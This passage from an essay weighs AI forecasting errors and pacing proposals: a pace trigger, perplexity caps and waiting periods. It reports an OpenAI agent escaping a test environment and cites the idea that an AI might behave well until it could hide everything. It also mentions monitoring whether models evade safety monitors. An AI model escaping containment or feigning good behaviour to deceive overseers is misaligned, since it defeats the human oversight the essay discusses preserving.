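Forecasters did not always underestimate progress, however. Epoch AI's group came close on most of its five benchmarks and was almost exactly right on two. Its large errors were underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Some of the more surprising misses also involve small tests, such as the 33% on hard programming problems, which was five problems out of fifteen.

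The misses are also related to one another. When reasoning models arrived, scores rose together in mathematics, programming and long tasks. Anyone who expected the older, slower pace to return was then wrong on every question at once, so their misses are closer to one mistake than to a long record of failure. The ranking of the groups also becomes less clear over a longer period and a wider range of subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 169 people on 38 questions they answered in 2022 about subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

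According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the statistician Nate Silver predicted in a 2025 podcast that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. By July 2026, the institute was reporting in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched them on the institute's own test.

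### Failing to compound, or the wrong rate?

Exponential-growth bias may explain these errors, and one of the panel's questions allows a rough check. On 20 April 2026, AI could complete tasks about 1.5 hours long at an 80% success rate. If this length was doubling every 131 days, as the better-known measure for a 50% success rate was, it would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. If it kept growing by the same number of minutes a day as in April, it would reach 3.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5.

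The bias would produce this error, but a forecaster without it could have made nearly the same prediction. Before 2024 the horizon grew about threefold a year, and someone who expected that pace to return would have predicted 3.2 hours. That person would have understood compounding but chosen the wrong rate.

Longer-range forecasts fit the bias less well. The panel also estimated when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. Superforecasters said 2028, about when a straight line through their own figures would reach eight hours. Experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, and a straight line from there would reach eight hours in 2029. So the public, and to a lesser degree the experts, seem to expect progress to slow down rather than continue at a steady rate. These medians come from separate questions, so they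 may not describe any one person's view.

People who work with exponentials every day also underestimated growth rates. Early in 2026, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* at the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 raises growth over a year from 4.5-fold to eightfold. Many of the forecasters whom Epoch AI studied also underestimated revenue growth in 2025. They assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

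Todd reports both kinds of error in his own forecasts. In early 2025, he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the old one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He found that his forecasts improved after he corrected for both errors. One person's account is weak evidence, but it distinguishes between two explanations, which the panel's answers cannot do.

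### What the public sees

The general public has changed its expectations least. Participants in the same panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts. The public's average rose by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25, although the models improved a great deal during that time.

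This measures what people expect, which differs somewhat from how fast AI seems to be moving. Someone can find the present pace bewildering even if their expectations of how much AI will matter have barely changed since last year. The Epoch AI survey has a similar limit. Few Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, but a person can notice rapid change and still worry more about prices or crime.

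The public's view may have stayed steady because people get used to each new ability, as Altman suggested when he wrote of wonders becoming routine. One programmer in the follow-up trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This shows that people come to depend on a tool, which could make them either more or less aware of how fast it is improving. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. One might expect the opposite if familiarity made improvements feel smaller, although experienced users may really get more out of the tools.

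Researchers could test habituation directly by asking people to rate a new ability when it appears and again a year later, or by having them go back to a two-year-old model for a day. Without such a test, habituation is only a plausible idea.

People may also judge AI by the system they use, and experience varies widely even among the best models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Measured against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, they were 17 percentage points apart, although they roughly tie on the ECI. An office worker with an older or free model, or a system restricted by the employer, will have a different experience again. Nobody has tested this explanation against people's beliefs about the pace either.

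### Too fast and too slow at once

People who follow AI closely will also overestimate its progress if they read benchmark scores as a measure of usable work. In Hong's results, neither of the two models that lead the ECI met the employee standard on any task. METR found a similar gap in programming, where software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

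| Source of error | Makes progress seem | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to compound | Too slow | Experiments on other subjects; AI forecasts fit only partly |
| Expecting the old trend to return | Too slow | Todd's account of his own errors |
| Getting used to new abilities | Too slow | Plausible, no direct test |
| Using an old or weak model | Too slow | Plausible, no direct test |
| Overestimating the time AI saves | Too fast | Randomised trial with early-2025 tools |
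| Counting work of little value | Too fast | Differences between survey questions |
| Reading test scores as usable work | Too fast | Expert review of AI's output |

People exaggerate AI progress mostly by overestimating how useful AI is now, and understate it mostly by underestimating what AI will be able to do in a year or two. One person can easily do both. A programmer might believe that today's model saves a fifth of the working day when it saves no time, and also fail to foresee that its successor will do the whole job.

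METR's survey may eventually show how common this combination is. Respondents estimated that their work was 1.3 times as valuable with AI as without it in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. They therefore predicted a smaller gain for the coming year than the one they believed they had just had. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecast was too low by their own later estimate. A trial run alongside the new survey could test whether that estimate was right.

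## Would a gradual change be safer?

A gradual change would give people more chances to correct mistakes, though they might not use them. They could watch weaker systems fail, work out why, and revise the rules. In a sudden explosion, they would need safeguards in place before the most dangerous systems existed.

### Preparing for each picture

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, considers the sudden case. Its many co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They warn that pandemics made with AI's help, attacks on infrastructure and mass job losses could arrive faster than society can adapt. People might have little oversight of the research, and a small lead in AI could become decisive. Even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke a conflict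 between countries.

Most of their recommendations would take time to put in place. They want governments to place auditors inside AI companies and to require reports on the pace of progress, the automation of research and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. They also suggest a limit on how fast AI abilities grow, a way to shut down dangerous experiments, and isolated networks for AI research. Countries would need to develop ways of verifying an agreement before they signed one.

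Lawmakers following ordinary procedures would struggle to keep up. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. If research ran ten times as fast, more than thirty years of progress at today's pace would happen in that time.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly, recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders, such as software developers, in adopting AI. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because if everyone depends on the same few models, one flaw can hurt everyone at once.

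Resilience depends on repeated correction, so it works only if society can survive each harm and has time to learn from it before the next. An intelligence explosion might not allow either. But if no explosion comes, confining AI to a few companies would concentrate power for little benefit. Advice for gradual change and advice for an explosion conflict most over who should have access to powerful AI, and much less over reporting and oversight.

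### From gradual to safe

Companies do sometimes learn from failures. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which helps explain why others might not do the same.

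A longer transition also means longer exposure to danger, so the extra time helps only if people use it to reduce the risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. Over 30 years, the total chance is 26%. If people learn enough to halve the yearly risk every five years, the total falls to about 9%. An intelligence explosion that lasted one year and carried a 15% risk would be safer than the gradual change with a constant yearly risk, but more dangerous than the one with a falling risk.

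A gradual change may not be safer, because it can lack an obvious moment to act. Each new system may be only slightly riskier than one that people have already accepted. Lessons from weaker systems may also not apply to stronger ones. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI would behave well until it was certain it could hide everything, years of good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety.

### Losing influence without a takeover

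In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden event. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI takes over these roles, people lose much of the bargaining power that makes institutions respond to them, even if they can still vote and choose what to buy.

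The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their income from AI could lobby for rules that favour it, and governments that depend on taxing those companies would have less reason to listen to citizens. AI-made culture might make the new arrangement seem natural. All of this could happen while every AI system follows its owner's instructions, so making each system obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

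One reply is that people could live off the AI systems and companies they own. This would help owners, but property rights depend on states that enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states to become less dependent on people. Countries that live on oil income are partly comparable. Many have unresponsive governments, but Norway is a stable democracy, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found oil. That suggests people could protect their influence by securing it early. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, so its example does not show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

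Another reply is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming and could agree on a remedy. Good advice would help, but it might not remove the pressure of competition. A firm that keeps people in charge can lose customers to one that doesn't, even if the owners of both would prefer that people stay in charge everywhere. AI advisers would have to help rivals reach and enforce an agreement as well as warn them.

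Economic bottlenecks are another reason to doubt that human influence would decline steadily. When AI writes a surveyor's reports for almost nothing, customers pay mainly for the inspection, which still needs a person. People keep some bargaining power as long as important work depends on them. But if machines learned the last of these tasks, that power could disappear quickly after decades of healthy-looking wages and employment, and ordinary economic statistics would give little warning.

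### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he encounters in San Francisco or on technology blogs is about a possible explosion and whether to slow AI down to prevent one. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion, which fits his earlier remark that he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects either way.

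If he is right about where AI ends up, many problems would arise even without an explosion. People would still have to decide who controls superhuman systems and how to share the income they produce. But the speed of change would determine whether people could decide after seeing the systems at work or would have to decide beforehand.

The evidence Smith reviews does not settle how fast AI will advance, so anyone preparing for it has to allow for both rapid and gradual progress. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to extraordinary within a few years because computers could check the answers.

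Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI from its speed and scale. He examines three predictions: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. He leans towards scepticism about all three, partly because such extreme changes are rare. But he thinks the strongest sceptical arguments show at most that the changes will be slower, more uneven or smaller than predicted, not that AI is heading in a different direction.

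He also warns against too much confidence in the slower timetable. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Sceptics would be unwise to assume that preparation can wait after such a miss, although a single miss doesn't show that forecasts of an explosion are right.

### Pace as a trigger

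Anthropic's safety policy tries to deal with uncertainty about the speed of progress by making that speed a trigger. As Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company meets its threshold for automated research if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it makes, or expects to make, as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace.

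For this second route, AI must be a plausible cause of the new pace, and that pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Anthropic must also think that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

The words "or expect" matter because measurements arrive late. Suppose a benchmark trend shows how fast research was going six months ago. By the time the trend shows that the pace has doubled, research will be going 2.8 times as fast as it originally was if the pace doubles every year, and eight times as fast if it doubles every three months. A trigger based only on past results would therefore work fairly well in a gradual change but badly in an explosion.

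A trigger based on forecasts can come in time, but outsiders find it harder to check. Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had done so, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. It did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

Zinner describes Anthropic's planned response to crossing the threshold as closer monitoring, and the company is not obliged to stop. It intends to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, test its models' alignment systematically and publish reports that outsiders review.

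In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said that one company's promise made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now includes recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One recommendation, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is to give a strong argument, at certain thresholds, that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

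### A limit on ability

In November, Pachocki proposed a limit on AI's ability instead of its speed of progress. Laboratories would agree not to cross certain levels of ability until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. He suggested perplexity as one of the measures. Perplexity, measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Lower is better for both.

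On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. The table shows his main evidence, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

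| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

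In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tries to work out how much a cap would slow progress. The paper estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If leading closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, which would about cancel the doubling METR found at Anthropic. The real effect could be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into other kinds of training.

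Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could cheat such a limit. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit then ended or someone broke it, ability could rise very quickly instead of gradually. They still support the limit because it would gain time and create a shared standard that people could improve.

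Kaplan would track ability after all training, whether models can evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors in the laboratories. His plan would catch progress that perplexity misses, but a company could hold down its benchmark scores too, for instance by not training for the tests. One advantage of a limit on ability over Anthropic's trigger is that it needs only a reliable ranking of models, while a rule about speed also needs an agreed way to extend the old trend.

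### A waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed slowing the self-improvement loop directly. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that progress had to slow so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed rules for legislation and announced some voluntary steps. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

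The wait would matter more as the loop got faster. The table shows the factor by which the wait would lengthen each cycle, assuming no useful research happens during it.

| Length of a cycle without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 30 days | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 7 days | 3 times | 14 times |

These figures are upper limits, because staff could continue their research with the previous model. The rule would also not cover gains that don't require a new model, such as better software around an existing one.

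A wait before every cycle would set a minimum generation time, so by Ord's result ability could never become infinite in a finite time. But it could still grow very quickly. If each cycle doubled ability, a 14-day minimum would allow 26 cycles a year and a gain of about 67 million-fold, while a 90-day minimum would allow four cycles and a 16-fold gain.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to driving near a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Even if self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, an assumption he calls optimistic, six waits would add only 84 days. Amodei himself calls the wait "a first small step", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on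 AI* (2026) reports that he said it could grow over time. For now, it is shorter than another delay at Anthropic. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, as Landymore notes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

### Steps that suit both pictures

A RAND strategy for the United States, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), is based on the view that nobody knows how the transition will unfold. It recommends spending money now to keep options open, for example on AI safety, ways to verify agreements, expertise in government and emergency plans.

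Several measures would be useful whether progress is sudden or gradual:

- Auditors inside laboratories could spot a loop that was starting to run away, and over a longer period they could track which decisions people had stopped making.
- Better protection of model weights would make it harder for a thief to start a race or misuse a model.
- Incident reports would help institutions learn over many years. In a fast takeoff, they might provide one of the few warnings.
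- Emergency plans for cyberattacks or sudden job losses would be worth having even if such shocks came from something other than AI.

Keeping people involved in important research decisions may be the most valuable of these steps. Narayanan argues that people do not need to supervise every task, as long as the whole process has enough points where they can exercise oversight. He welcomes the bottleneck this creates, and thinks a fully closed loop of self-improvement is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Human approval would slow an intelligence explosion, and in a gradual change it would preserve some of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

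Human review would also cause a greater relative delay as AI improved. If an AI system needs a month to prepare a decision, a two-day human review adds about 7% to the time. If the system needs only an hour, the same review makes the process 49 times as long, which gives a company that skips it a large advantage. Companies are therefore most likely to abandon voluntary review when research is moving fastest, unless their competitors have to follow the same rule.
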